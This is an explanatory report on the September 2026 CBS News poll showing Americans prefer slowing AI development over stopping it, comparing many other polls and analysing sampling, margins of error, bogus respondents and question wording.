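# The September 2026 CBS News Poll on Slowing AI Development

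## What the poll asked and what it found

The CBS News poll on artificial intelligence (AI) is a survey of American public opinion that the broadcaster published on 18 September 2026. Its main finding is that Americans want the development of AI to slow down but not to stop. Anthony Salvanto, who runs the network's surveys, wrote up the results with Jennifer De Pinto and Fred Backus in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They also reported that Americans are hopeful about scientific advances from AI, that they fear for jobs, and that most of them worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. (A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one.)

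The poll came out during a public argument about frontier AI, the most capable models at the time and the work of building their successors. Heads of the companies that build those models had called for a slowdown that month, and President Donald Trump had rejected the idea.

This report lacks the September percentages, so it gives only the direction of each result. It also lacks the exact wording of the questions and the interview dates, and it does not identify one worry about AI models that CBS found to be even more common than the worry about models acting on their own. The wording and numbers are available for several related questions that CBS asked in May 2026, and they give some idea of how large the September percentages may be.

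### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Slowing AI development means continuing it at a lower speed, by any method. For example, a government could require months of testing before a company releases a model, or companies could agree to wait before training the next one. A pause halts development for a set time or until someone meets a condition, such as proof that the next model is safe. Stopping means ending development with no stated condition for resuming.

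Slowing, pausing and stopping can overlap in practice. Suppose a company builds a new model every six months, and a law then makes it wait three months before starting on the next. The law imposes pauses, but it also slows the company's pace by a third, to one model every nine months. A pause that lasts until someone proves a model safe would become a stop if nobody ever found the proof. Two people who both favor "a pause until it's safe" could therefore want quite different things, depending on how hard they think the proof would be.

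CBS's headline contrasts slowing AI development with stopping it and doesn't mention pausing. Someone who wants a halt until developers can show that their models are safe wants more than a slowdown but less than a permanent stop. If the poll offered only the choices in the headline, people with this view had to pick whichever seemed closer, and it isn't obvious which that would be.

The size of the group that preferred slowing is also uncertain. In its label for the video accompanying the article, CBS News attributed that preference to "most Americans". Pollsters ordinarily use "most" for more than half, so the natural reading is that more than half chose slowing by itself. But slowing may have been the most popular answer and reached a majority only when combined with stopping. Either result would show majority support for slowing or stopping, though only the first would show that most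 people preferred the middle option.

A general preference for slowing AI development also doesn't specify who would slow it or what the tradeoffs would be. A person can want slower development but oppose any particular law that would bring it about, or want companies to slow down voluntarily without government involvement. The headline result is best read as showing that Americans want AI companies to move more slowly than they do now, but not to stop.

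### Hopes and worries

CBS News reported that the public thinks AI could do good or harm, and is more pessimistic than optimistic overall. People are hopeful about AI's effect on science. Jobs are the best-known worry, but the fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people is more striking.

"Most" is a strong result for a fear of that kind, but worrying about something is different from expecting it. Someone who thinks an autonomous AI is fairly unlikely to cause harm may still worry, because the harm could be very large. "Harm people" also covers a wide range, from an AI system that cuts off a hospital's power to one that threatens everyone alive.

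Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published twelve days later, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, the most extreme of the possible harms. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, commented that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The Quinnipiac figure can't substitute for the CBS one, because survival is a much narrower subject than harm, and the two organizations may have used different cutoffs for counting an answer as worried. It does make CBS's "most" easier to believe, because if nearly three quarters of people are concerned about human survival, it is no surprise that a majority worry about some lesser harm from AI.

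A third survey asked about the same fear as a matter of government policy. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), published by the Associated Press, reported that about 8 in 10 adults consider it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting the workforce. The two worries that CBS reported in September, about autonomous models and about jobs, were therefore about equally common in October, at least as priorities for the government.

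### What CBS had asked in May

The hopes and the job worries predated the September poll. CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 May and asked whether AI will raise the number of jobs in the country, lower it or leave it unchanged. In that poll, 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect.

CBS then asked whether US government policy will make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. Only 6% said it certainly will and 26% said it probably will, while 47% said it probably will not and 20% said it certainly will not. Two thirds of adults therefore doubted in May that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, which makes it harder to read a wish for slower AI as confidence in regulators. Some of these adults may want a slowdown because they don't trust the government to keep up, while others may doubt that the government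 could manage a slowdown either.

The last of the May questions on AI was about the motives of AI companies and developers. CBS asked whether they "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things, and people answered yes or no to each. The table gives the results for all the May questions, with differences by sex, race and education. The row on government policy combines the answers "probably will not" and "certainly will not". CBS split only white respondents by education.

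| Answer in May 2026 | All | Men | Women | White | Black | Hispanic | White, no degree | White, four-year degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will decrease the number of jobs | 65% | 65% | 65% | 69% | 54% | 60% | 66% | 73% |
| Government policy will not ensure appropriate use | 67% | 65% | 70% | 69% | 65% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Companies want to make tasks easier | 68% | 69% | 67% | 68% | 65% | 71% | 64% | 75% |
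| Companies want to replace human workers | 78% | 77% | 79% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 77% | 80% |
| Companies want to give themselves more power | 78% | 77% | 78% | 80% | 71% | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Companies want scientific and medical advances | 71% | 73% | 70% | 73% | 70% | 70% | 72% | 76% |

The motive questions help with CBS's later description of a public that sees both good and bad in AI. A mixed public could consist of two camps, one hopeful and one fearful. The May numbers rule out a clean division of that sort. Since 78% said that companies want to replace human workers and 71% said that they want scientific and medical advances, and the two shares add up to 149%, at least 49% of adults must have said yes to both. The true overlap is probably larger, because 49% is the lowest figure that the arithmetic allows. About half the country or more, then, credited the same companies with wanting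 to advance medicine and wanting to put people out of work. (These were questions about what companies are trying to do. A person could believe that a company aims at medical advances and still doubt that it will achieve any.)

Someone who holds both beliefs has a clear reason to prefer slowing AI development over stopping it or continuing at full speed. Stopping would give up the medical advances, and full speed would bring the job losses sooner. This is only a plausible link between the two polls, because none of CBS's published May questions covered slowing or stopping.

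Men and women answered almost identically. The gap between white and Black respondents on jobs, 69% against 54%, is much too wide to be due to chance, while differences of two or three points could easily be sampling error. White respondents with a four-year degree were more likely than those without one to say yes to every motive on the list, flattering or unflattering, and were also more likely to expect fewer jobs. The widest gap between these two groups was on making tasks easier, at 75% against 64%.

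CBS also covered restricting AI in a March survey of 2,500 adults. People who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs were relatively more likely to favor restriction, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026). The survey also found some skepticism about the armed forces using AI to analyze military and intelligence data, especially among people who would not want AI to handle their own finances or drive their taxi. Wariness about one use of AI seems to carry over to others. Restricting AI is different from slowing its development, since a government could ban AI in taxis or military analysis without delaying new models.

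### The argument in the weeks before the poll

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies released an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, the use of AI systems to build further AI systems. In the terms above, this is a request about slowing. It is a cautious one because the signers wanted governments to be able to control the speed of development but did not ask them to reduce it immediately.

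Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September and called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Ortutay and Sanders write that such calls were meant to let government regulation catch up. President Trump objected that a slowdown would give China an advantage. On 14 September he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

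Those two objections are separate. The argument about China, if valid, applies even if AI is dangerous, whereas calling the fears a hoax denies that there is a danger to slow down for. CBS found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, which is at odds with the "hoax" remark but has no bearing on the argument about China.

How much of this people had heard depends on when CBS interviewed them. All the interviews were over by 18 September. CBS's spring surveys spent three or four days on interviews, and YouGov's filename for the May results on AI includes the date 17 May, two days after the last interview. If the September poll followed a similar schedule, its interviews would have fallen within about a week of publication. They would have come well after the July letter, and Trump's remark of 14 September would have come just before or during them. The executives'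 calls for a slowdown would also have been recent news, since the Associated Press story about them that Ortutay and Sanders link to is dated 16 September.

CBS's publishing habits suggest that the interviews took place after the July letter, but this isn't certain. CBS News doesn't always publish all its results at once, and a note in its May results mentions questions held for future release. For the interviews to predate the letter, though, CBS would have had to hold the results for more than seven weeks, which seems unlikely for a poll on such a topical subject.

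If the interviews did take place that week, respondents answered just after some of the industry's most prominent figures had endorsed slowing. Their support may have made slowing look like the respectable middle choice. It may equally have changed very little, since in May, months before any of these announcements, two thirds of adults already expected AI to lead to job losses.

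## How the sample was drawn and what the margin of error covers

The pollster, sample size and margin of error of the September poll are unconfirmed, but CBS's other 2026 polls are a good guide to them. YouGov conducted both of the earlier polls that asked about AI, with margins of error of ±2.2 percentage points in March (CBS News, 2026) and ±2.7 in May. CBS's poll of 21–23 October had 2,355 interviews and a margin of ±2.6. So YouGov very probably conducted the September poll too and interviewed about 2,000 to 2,500 people, as in the other three polls. The calculations below use the May poll as a stand-in because CBS published the most detail about it.

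### From the panel to the weighted sample

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. It advertises for members on its website and pays them to take part. For each survey, it selects members who together resemble the adult population, interviews them online and then weights their answers.

Weighting means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on known traits. Suppose 1,000 people take a survey and only 100 are under 30, when a representative sample would include 200. The pollster counts each young respondent twice and everyone else about 0.89 times. CBS weighted its March and May polls by gender, age, race and education, using Census Bureau surveys as the target, and also by 2024 presidential vote. A sample can match the census and still contain too many Democrats. In May the weights ranged from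 0.1 to 5.0, so the most heavily weighted respondent counted 50 times as much as the least heavily weighted.

For some clients, YouGov adds a step called matching. Cluverius and Castro Cornejo (2026), in *National Survey of American Adults*, describe how it worked for a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll in March. YouGov started from a "modeled frame", a file of records that stands in for the adult population, built from census data and an exit poll. It interviewed 1,092 panel members and kept the 1,000 who best matched the frame on gender, age, race and education. It then compared those 1,000 with the frame on a longer list of traits, including region and home ownership, and gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Finally, it adjusted the sample to match the 2024 vote and combinations of gender, age, race and education. CBS doesn't mention matching in its description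 of the May poll, so CBS may not use this step.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, sampled differently for the poll behind Ortutay and Sanders's article. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) explains that they interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, online and by telephone, between 24 and 28 September. AmeriSpeak is a probability panel, meaning that NORC recruits members by random selection from a list covering nearly all households, and nobody can volunteer. NORC therefore knows the chance that it invited any given household, whereas nobody knows how likely any given adult is to have joined YouGov's panel.

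A randomly recruited sample can still need a lot of weighting. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 people who were Democrats or leaned Democratic and only 669 on the Republican side, although the 2024 election split almost evenly. Defenders of opt-in panels also rightly point out that most households decline invitations to join a probability panel, so its members are partly self-selected too. But a pollster who starts from a random list at least knows who was invited.

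### Calculating the margin of error

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone may move a percentage. Pollsters usually state it at 95% confidence. If they could repeat the whole survey many times, about 95 in 100 of the results would land within the margin of their average. The formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(design effect × p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of people interviewed, p is the share who gave a particular answer, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Pollsters normally publish the margin for p = 0.5, where it is widest. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance, or average squared error, of an estimate. Uneven weights increase the variance because a few people's answers count for a lot, and it is partly luck who those people are. In the example with 100 young respondents who each count twice,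 the design effect is about 1.11. The 1,000 interviews then give only as precise an estimate as 900 from a simple random sample with equal weights, and pollsters call this number the effective sample size.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a probability-panel survey from the University of Pennsylvania, reports every number in the formula, so its results can be used to check the formula. With 1,320 adults and a design effect of 1.67, the formula gives ±3.49 points, and the published margin is ±3.48. The center interviewed its sample in two batches, of 652 and 668 people, for which the formula gives ±4.96 and ±4.89. The published margins are ±4.97 and ±4.88. Rounding of the design effects is enough to explain the differences.

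CBS didn't publish a design effect for its May poll, but one can be calculated from the published margin of error. A simple random sample of 2,064 people would have a margin of ±2.16 points. The published margin of ±2.7 is 1.25 times as wide. Since the margin grows with the square root of the design effect, the design effect must be about 1.25 squared, or roughly 1.6, and the effective sample about 1,300. The weights give a similar figure. CBS News reported that they had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.8. In the formula CBS uses, the design effect is one plus the square of that standard deviation, or 1.64.

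The same arithmetic, applied to each poll's published margin of error, gives the other design effects in the table, except Annenberg's. The Annenberg center published its own.

| Poll (2026) | Panel | Adults interviewed | Margin | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News, March | Opt-in | 2,500 | ±2.2 | 1.3 | about 2,000 |
| CBS News, May | Opt-in | 2,064 | ±2.7 | 1.6 | about 1,300 |
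| Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, March | Opt-in | 1,000 | ±4.05 | 1.7 | about 590 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Probability | 1,320 | ±3.48 | 1.67 | about 790 |
| Labow, September | Probability | 2,140 | ±2.9 | 1.9 | about 1,100 |

AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people in September than CBS did in May, but its margin of error is wider. This doesn't show that the CBS poll was more accurate, because the margin covers only random sampling error and doesn't reflect the main advantage of AP-NORC's probability panel.

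Subgroups have much wider margins than the full sample. With the May design effect, a group of 400 people has a margin of ±6.1 points. Adults under 30 are roughly that size of group, with a weighted number of 415 in May. AP-NORC published a margin of ±6.6 for its 405 independents, so the estimate is about right. The margin on the difference between two groups of 400 is wider, at nearly 9 points, because chance affects both groups. The 15-point gap between white and Black respondents on whether AI will reduce the number of jobs is well outside the margin for that comparison, which is about 8 points. A 5-point gap between young and old respondents could easily be due to chance.

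Lopsided results have smaller margins of error than the published one. The margin is about ±2.2 points for the 78% who said in May that AI companies want to replace human workers, and about ±1.3 points for the 6% who were certain that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI.

### Who joins a panel

In its note on the May poll, CBS News defined the margin as a distance from the estimate's "expected value", which is the average YouGov would get by repeating the same selection and weighting many times. That average can differ from the truth if panel members differ from the public in some way the weights don't capture. More interviews won't help, because every repetition has the same error. In the same note, CBS listed selection bias, both in who joins the panel and in who responds to a given survey, among the errors the margin leaves out.

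Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center measured how large such errors tend to be in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). They surveyed three opt-in samples and three probability samples and compared the answers with 28 known figures, such as government statistics. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability samples by 2.6. An error of 6 points would be more than twice CBS's stated margin but would still leave a 65% majority at 59%.

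The obvious worry for a poll about AI is that people who take online surveys for money are unusually comfortable with technology. CBS doesn't weight by use of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Non-users made up 21% of its sample and heavy users 34%. Suppose that an opt-in panel had only 10% non-users and 45% heavy users. The overall share expecting a negative impact would fall from 39% to about 36%, and the share who think the government has done too little to regulate AI would fall from 68% to 67%. So even a badly skewed panel would get these results only slightly wrong, and the skew would make the public look less wary than it is. (Annenberg's panel is also online, so it may itself miss some of the people who avoid computers.)

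Panel members may be unusual in other ways that nobody has measured, and the best check for these is a poll with a different kind of sample. Two probability panels gave almost the same result on whether AI is moving too fast, with 64% agreeing in AP-NORC's September poll and 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February. Thinking that AI is moving too fast is not quite the same as wanting it slowed, but these polls make it hard to argue that the wariness CBS found is a product of YouGov's panel.

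### Careless, bogus and AI-generated answers

Some people who take surveys for money don't read the questions, and some lie about who they are. *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (Courtney Kennedy and colleagues, Pew, 2020) examined more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources, four of them opt-in and two recruited by random selection of addresses. The study classified 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources as bogus, compared with 1% in the address-recruited panels, based on signs such as nonsensical written answers and approval of everything the survey asked about.

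The bogus answers leaned positive, which makes them more of a problem than random answers would be. Among the bogus respondents, 78% said they approved of President Trump's performance and 84% said they approved of the 2010 health care law, though few real voters would hold both views. This bias affects yes-or-no questions like the ones CBS asked in May about the motives of AI companies. If 7% of that sample had said yes to everything, the minimum share who believed both that companies want to replace workers and that they want scientific advances would drop from 49% to about 45%. It's less clear which way such respondents would skew the results of a question that offers slowing and stopping as alternatives, since neither is an obvious "yes".

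Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare opinions most. In December 2023, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* found that 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Mercer, Kennedy and Scott Keeter put the question to Pew's own probability panel and found 3% (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults*, 2024). CBS's May poll may show a trace of the same problem. Among adults under 30, 13% said that government policy will "certainly" ensure appropriate use of AI, compared with between 3% and 5% in every older group. Young people may really be more trusting, but bogus respondents also tend to produce a small bump of confident, positive answers among the young.

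AI has since made it cheaper to fake survey responses. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he built to take online surveys as an invented person. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer that pollsters use to catch people and programs that aren't reading. Each interview cost about five cents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election. His study demonstrated what someone could do, but it didn't estimate how many fake responses are in any real poll, including CBS's.

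Pollsters have several defenses against fake respondents, but some have become less effective. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that works on AI policy, weighted respondents partly by whether they passed attention checks. That should reduce the influence of careless people, but it would do almost nothing against an agent like Westwood's. A long record of each panel member is probably more useful. For its *Economist* polls, YouGov weights by the party that members named around November 2024, so it can compare many members' current answers with those they gave years ago. A newly created fake has no such history. Probability panels have the simplest protection because nobody can sign up a thousand fakes, though a real member could still have a chatbot answer the survey.

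Most people in a well-run panel also seem to answer sincerely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. Perfect consistency would produce a correlation of 1, and random clicking would produce one near zero. Annenberg used a probability panel, so this result is only indirect evidence about YouGov's panel.

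### How much error it would take

Fake respondents are more likely to create a false majority when the result is close. In CBS's May poll, 65% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If 7% of the sample was fake and every fake gave that answer, the figure among real people would still be 62%. Under the same worst-case assumption, fakes would have to make up 30% of the sample, or about 620 of the 2,064 people interviewed, for the majority to be false. If the result had been 52%, fakes making up 4% of the sample, or about 80 people, could have produced the majority on their own, and so could ordinary sampling error.

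If a large majority in the September poll chose either slowing or stopping AI development, neither sampling error nor a realistic number of fake responses could overturn that result. Selection bias could overturn it only if it were several times its usual size, and the probability panels show no sign of that. But if the share who chose slowing alone was only just above half, any of these errors could have pushed it past half.

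The margin of error also leaves out the effect of the questions. Pollsters can easily control some of this effect. For example, when AP-NORC asked whether the country is heading in the right direction, it reversed the order of the answers for half of its sample so that any tendency to pick the first option would cancel out. The choice of options is harder to correct for, because everyone in the sample gets the same ones.

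## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked 1,007 likely voters twice about a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. In the next question the alternative was mandatory safety measures, and only 21% chose the ban.

If changing the alternative offered can move support for a halt by 42 points, CBS's headline that Americans want AI slowed but not stopped may depend on the choices CBS gave them. Other pollsters' questions suggest that support for slowing AI holds up when the wording changes. Support for stopping it depends much more on the other choices offered and on whether the halt comes with a condition for ending it.

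### Four kinds of pace question

A pace question is a poll question that asks whether AI development is too fast or too slow, or whether it should speed up, slow down or stop. Some pollsters ask only what people think of the current speed. AP-NORC did this in the September 2026 poll that Labow reported, as did Pew Research Center, Fox News (2026) and YouGov in two polls for *The Economist*.

Other poll questions make people choose between caution and speed, and give a reason or a drawback for each. *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) reported one such question from the Axios Harris poll, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported another from a Fox News poll. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, too little regulation or too much.

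Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) used a seven-point scale, which let people place themselves between two opposing views.

The remaining questions are about a pause. YouGov (2023) and the research group Rethink Priorities (2023) asked about a six-month pause that an open letter had just proposed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) asked about a pause until governments had stronger rules. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) asked about a pause until someone had proved the technology safe. The institute had a stake in the answer because it campaigns for limits on AI and led the 2023 open letter.

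In the table, quotation marks show words from the pollsters' own questions or reports. The other entries are paraphrases.

| Type | Poll | Dates and sample | Question | National result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Labow | 24–28 Sept 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Judgement | Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing "too quickly", "too slowly" or "at about the right pace"? ("Not sure" also offered) | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
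| Judgement | YouGov | 9–11 May 2026, adults | Is AI advancing too fast or too slowly? | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly |
| Judgement | YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026, 1,604 adult citizens | A similar question | 65% too quickly, 22% about right, 1% too slowly |
| Judgement | Fox News | 23–26 Jan 2026, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | About 60% too quickly, about 30% right pace, 6% too slowly |
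| Forced choice | Axios | May 2025, US public | Develop AI slowly and get it right, though breakthroughs come later, or quickly, though mistakes happen? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Forced choice | Balara | 12–15 Dec 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, about 20% rapidly |
| Forced choice | Napolitan News Service | 9–10 March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead? | 43% limited, 33% strict, 23% not sure |
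| Scale | Verasight | 18–24 Jan 2024, 1,000 adults | From 1, "Speed up AI development", to 7, "Slow down AI development" | 47% slower, 24% faster, 29% at the midpoint |
| Pause | YouGov | 3 April 2023, 20,810 adults | "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development" | 69% support |
| Pause | Rethink Priorities | April 2023, 2,444 adults | A similar pause, with an opposing view and a neutral answer | 51% support, 25% oppose, 20% neutral, 4% don't know |
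| Pause | Verasight | 30 July–4 Aug 2025, 1,509 adults | A pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place" | 67% favor, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Slowing | Future of Life Institute | 29 Sept–5 Oct 2025, 2,000 adults | "slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% support |
| Pause | Future of Life Institute | Same survey | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
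| Pause | AIPI | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Companies should not build AI "smarter than humans until they can demonstrate they can control them" | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
| Pause | AIPI | Same survey | A ban on more powerful AI until it is proven safe, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 19% not sure |
| Pause | AIPI | Same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures? | 21% ban, 66% safety measures, 13% not sure |

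### Judging the speed and wanting it changed

Someone can think that AI is developing "too fast" without calling to "slow it down", perhaps because they doubt that anyone could. According to Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, a write-up of polling from March 2026, 66% of Americans thought that the pace of AI development was too fast and 76% thought that people just need to keep up with it. At least 42% must have held both views, so many people who complain about the speed seem to be resigned to it.

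Reports of a poll result can easily turn a judgement about the pace of AI into a demand to slow it down. The Ipsos headline presented the 66% as a belief that AI "needs to slow down", and the *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group, described it the same way. The memo does not mention that Ipsos also described the finding as a view about the current pace.

Slowing AI development can also be more popular than the view that it is moving too fast. The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% of Americans in 2023 thought AI development was too fast, but 71% supported government regulation that slows it. At least 22% therefore supported slowing AI without saying that it was moving too fast. The survey also found that 19% were uncertain about the pace, and people who are uncertain may still want to slow AI as a precaution.

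Fox News's two polls have a similar gap. About 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development in December 2025, but six weeks later only 6 in 10 said AI was moving too quickly. The January question was about the use of AI, which could spread quickly even if development stopped. Unless opinion shifted sharply between the two polls, roughly one voter in five wanted careful development but didn't object to the current speed.

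The judgement that AI is developing too fast is fairly firm. Pew Research Center (2026) offered "not sure" as an answer in February, and 16% chose it. In AP-NORC's September poll, the three answers about speed covered 99% of respondents. The extra answer barely changed the "too fast" share. Pew's undecided respondents seem to have come from the other two groups, since "about right" was 8 points lower than in AP-NORC's poll and "too slow" was 6 points lower.

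YouGov's two results from May and early June are further apart, at 71% and 65%. *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) gives the later poll's sample as 1,604. A 6-point drop is slightly more than chance would usually produce between two polls of that size. YouGov describes the earlier question only as "similar", so a change of wording may account for some of the drop.

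### What comes attached to each option

Forced choices between caution and speed tend to produce large majorities for caution, partly because of the consequences pollsters attach to each option. The Axios question paired slow development with getting AI right the first time, and fast development with mistakes. Slow development also meant delayed breakthroughs, but a delay is easier to accept than a mistake. Many of the 77% who chose slow development may have been choosing quality more than pace.

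The fast option in Balara's article came with a stronger argument, that it would keep the US ahead of countries like China, but only about 2 in 10 voters chose it. The China argument may persuade more voters when the question presents China taking the lead as a risk of caution. Napolitan asked whether voters were more concerned about limited regulation or about strict regulation that might let a country like China become the world leader in AI. Concern about limited regulation led by just 10 points, and nearly a quarter of voters weren't sure.

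Voters in the Fox poll could choose careful development without conceding that China would get ahead. In the Napolitan poll, the cautious option included the possible loss of the lead. That probably explains some of the difference, but the Napolitan poll also offered "strict government regulations" as the only form of caution, and some people who like careful development dislike government rules.

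### The pull of the middle

A middle option gives people who are torn a way to avoid choosing. Before showing its seven-point scale, Verasight gave one argument for each side: AI could make lives better and economies richer, but it could also be unsafe and disrupt people's livelihoods. Then 29% put themselves exactly at the midpoint. As a result, fewer than half of respondents were on the side of slowing AI, even though they outnumbered the other side by almost two to one. (Verasight's summary gives the sample size as 3,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The stated margin of error, ±3.5 points, fits 1,000.)

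In Verasight's poll, 24% chose the fast side of the scale, very close to the 23% who chose speed sixteen months later in the Axios Harris poll, which had no middle option. If everyone at Verasight's midpoint had been forced to choose and had picked slowing, the result would have been 76% to 24%. The match may be partly luck, since opinion may have changed between the polls and the Axios question was worded more favorably to caution. Still, it suggests that people in the middle lean toward caution when they have to choose.

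Slowing is the middle option if the alternatives are continuing as now and stopping. People who want some restraint, but haven't thought much about how much, can pick it without committing to anything drastic. If the choices were instead to continue as now, pause until AI is proven safe, or ban it forever, the pause would be in the middle and would probably attract many of the people who otherwise choose slowing.

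### Agreeing with whatever is on offer

Some people agree with a statement because agreeing is easier or more polite than objecting, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. The Sentience Institute tested for it by reversing a question. 71% were in favor when asked whether they supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% were opposed when asked whether they opposed it, which leaves at most 63% in favor. Reversing the question therefore lowered measured support by at least 8 points. The midpoint between 71% and 63% is 67%, still a clear majority.

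Acquiescence probably also helped AIPI reach 82% agreement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Taken literally, the statement calls for a pause, but AIPI named no alternative or downside. When the same voters had to choose between a ban and safety measures, only 21% chose the ban. At least 61% of the sample therefore agreed with the statement but did not choose the ban. Some of them had good reasons, since AI "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than AI more powerful than today's, and "ban" is a harsher word than "should not build".

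Acquiescence can inflate support for a popular idea, but it evidently doesn't create a majority for every statement. YouGov showed respondents statements by AI leaders, critics of AI and Pope Leo XIV without saying whose they were. Of the respondents, 65% agreed that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and 54% agreed that it will change jobs as earlier technologies did. But only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, while 50% disagreed.

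### Pauses that end when someone meets a condition

The Future of Life Institute's survey gave respondents more background than most polls do. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, includes the two descriptions they received. The first said expert-level AI would pursue complex goals independently and match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. The second said superhuman AI would far exceed the best humans at virtually all thinking tasks, and that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. Both said that supporters see great benefits and critics see serious risks.

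Respondents also rated possible risks, including human extinction. If the questions followed the order in the firm's report, people had just considered extinction when they gave their views on a pause. Their answers may be better informed than those in a typical poll, but thinking about the dangers first may also have influenced what they said.

Respondents rated each approach to AI development separately, so nobody had to choose between slowing and pausing. Since 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, at least 37% supported both. Among people who work in AI and machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both, although the two are hard to reconcile.

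The institute also asked how each type of AI should be developed and allowed only one answer. This question is the closest available test of how people divide between pausing and stopping. On expert-level AI, 17% said that nobody should ever develop it, and 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe and controllable. On superhuman AI, 30% chose "never" and about 34% wanted to wait for proof. Only 5% wanted either type developed as quickly as possible. Someone could accurately report that most Americans don't want advanced AI stopped by counting only the "never" answers, or that most want a halt by also counting the people waiting for proof.

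Support for a pause seems to depend surprisingly little on how hard the condition for ending it would be to meet. In Verasight's poll, 67% supported a pause until there were stronger regulations, which lawmakers could achieve by passing a law. Support was 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll, where the pause would last until there was proof of safety, which might never come. The polls differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but many people seem to respond to the idea of a pause without working out how long it would last.

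Other details can matter more, as the 2023 polls on a six-month pause show. YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter and quoted its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported the pause. Another YouGov poll tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% support, according to Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' own poll mentioned only "some" technology leaders, included the view of other leaders who disagreed, and offered a neutral answer; it found 51% support.

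Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. Including the opposing view probably wasn't enough by itself, because YouGov also included one in one of its three wordings and still found 60% support. The vaguer "some", the neutral answer or a difference between the samples could each have contributed. The researchers also worried that people might make up "pseudo-opinions" on the spot when asked about such an unfamiliar subject, which would help explain why small changes moved the result so much.

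### One set of opinions, two majorities

Wording can cause a large swing even when respondents aren't making up opinions. People whose views stay the same can produce a majority for slowing on one question and a majority for a pause on another. AIPI's June 2026 results provide realistic numbers for an example.

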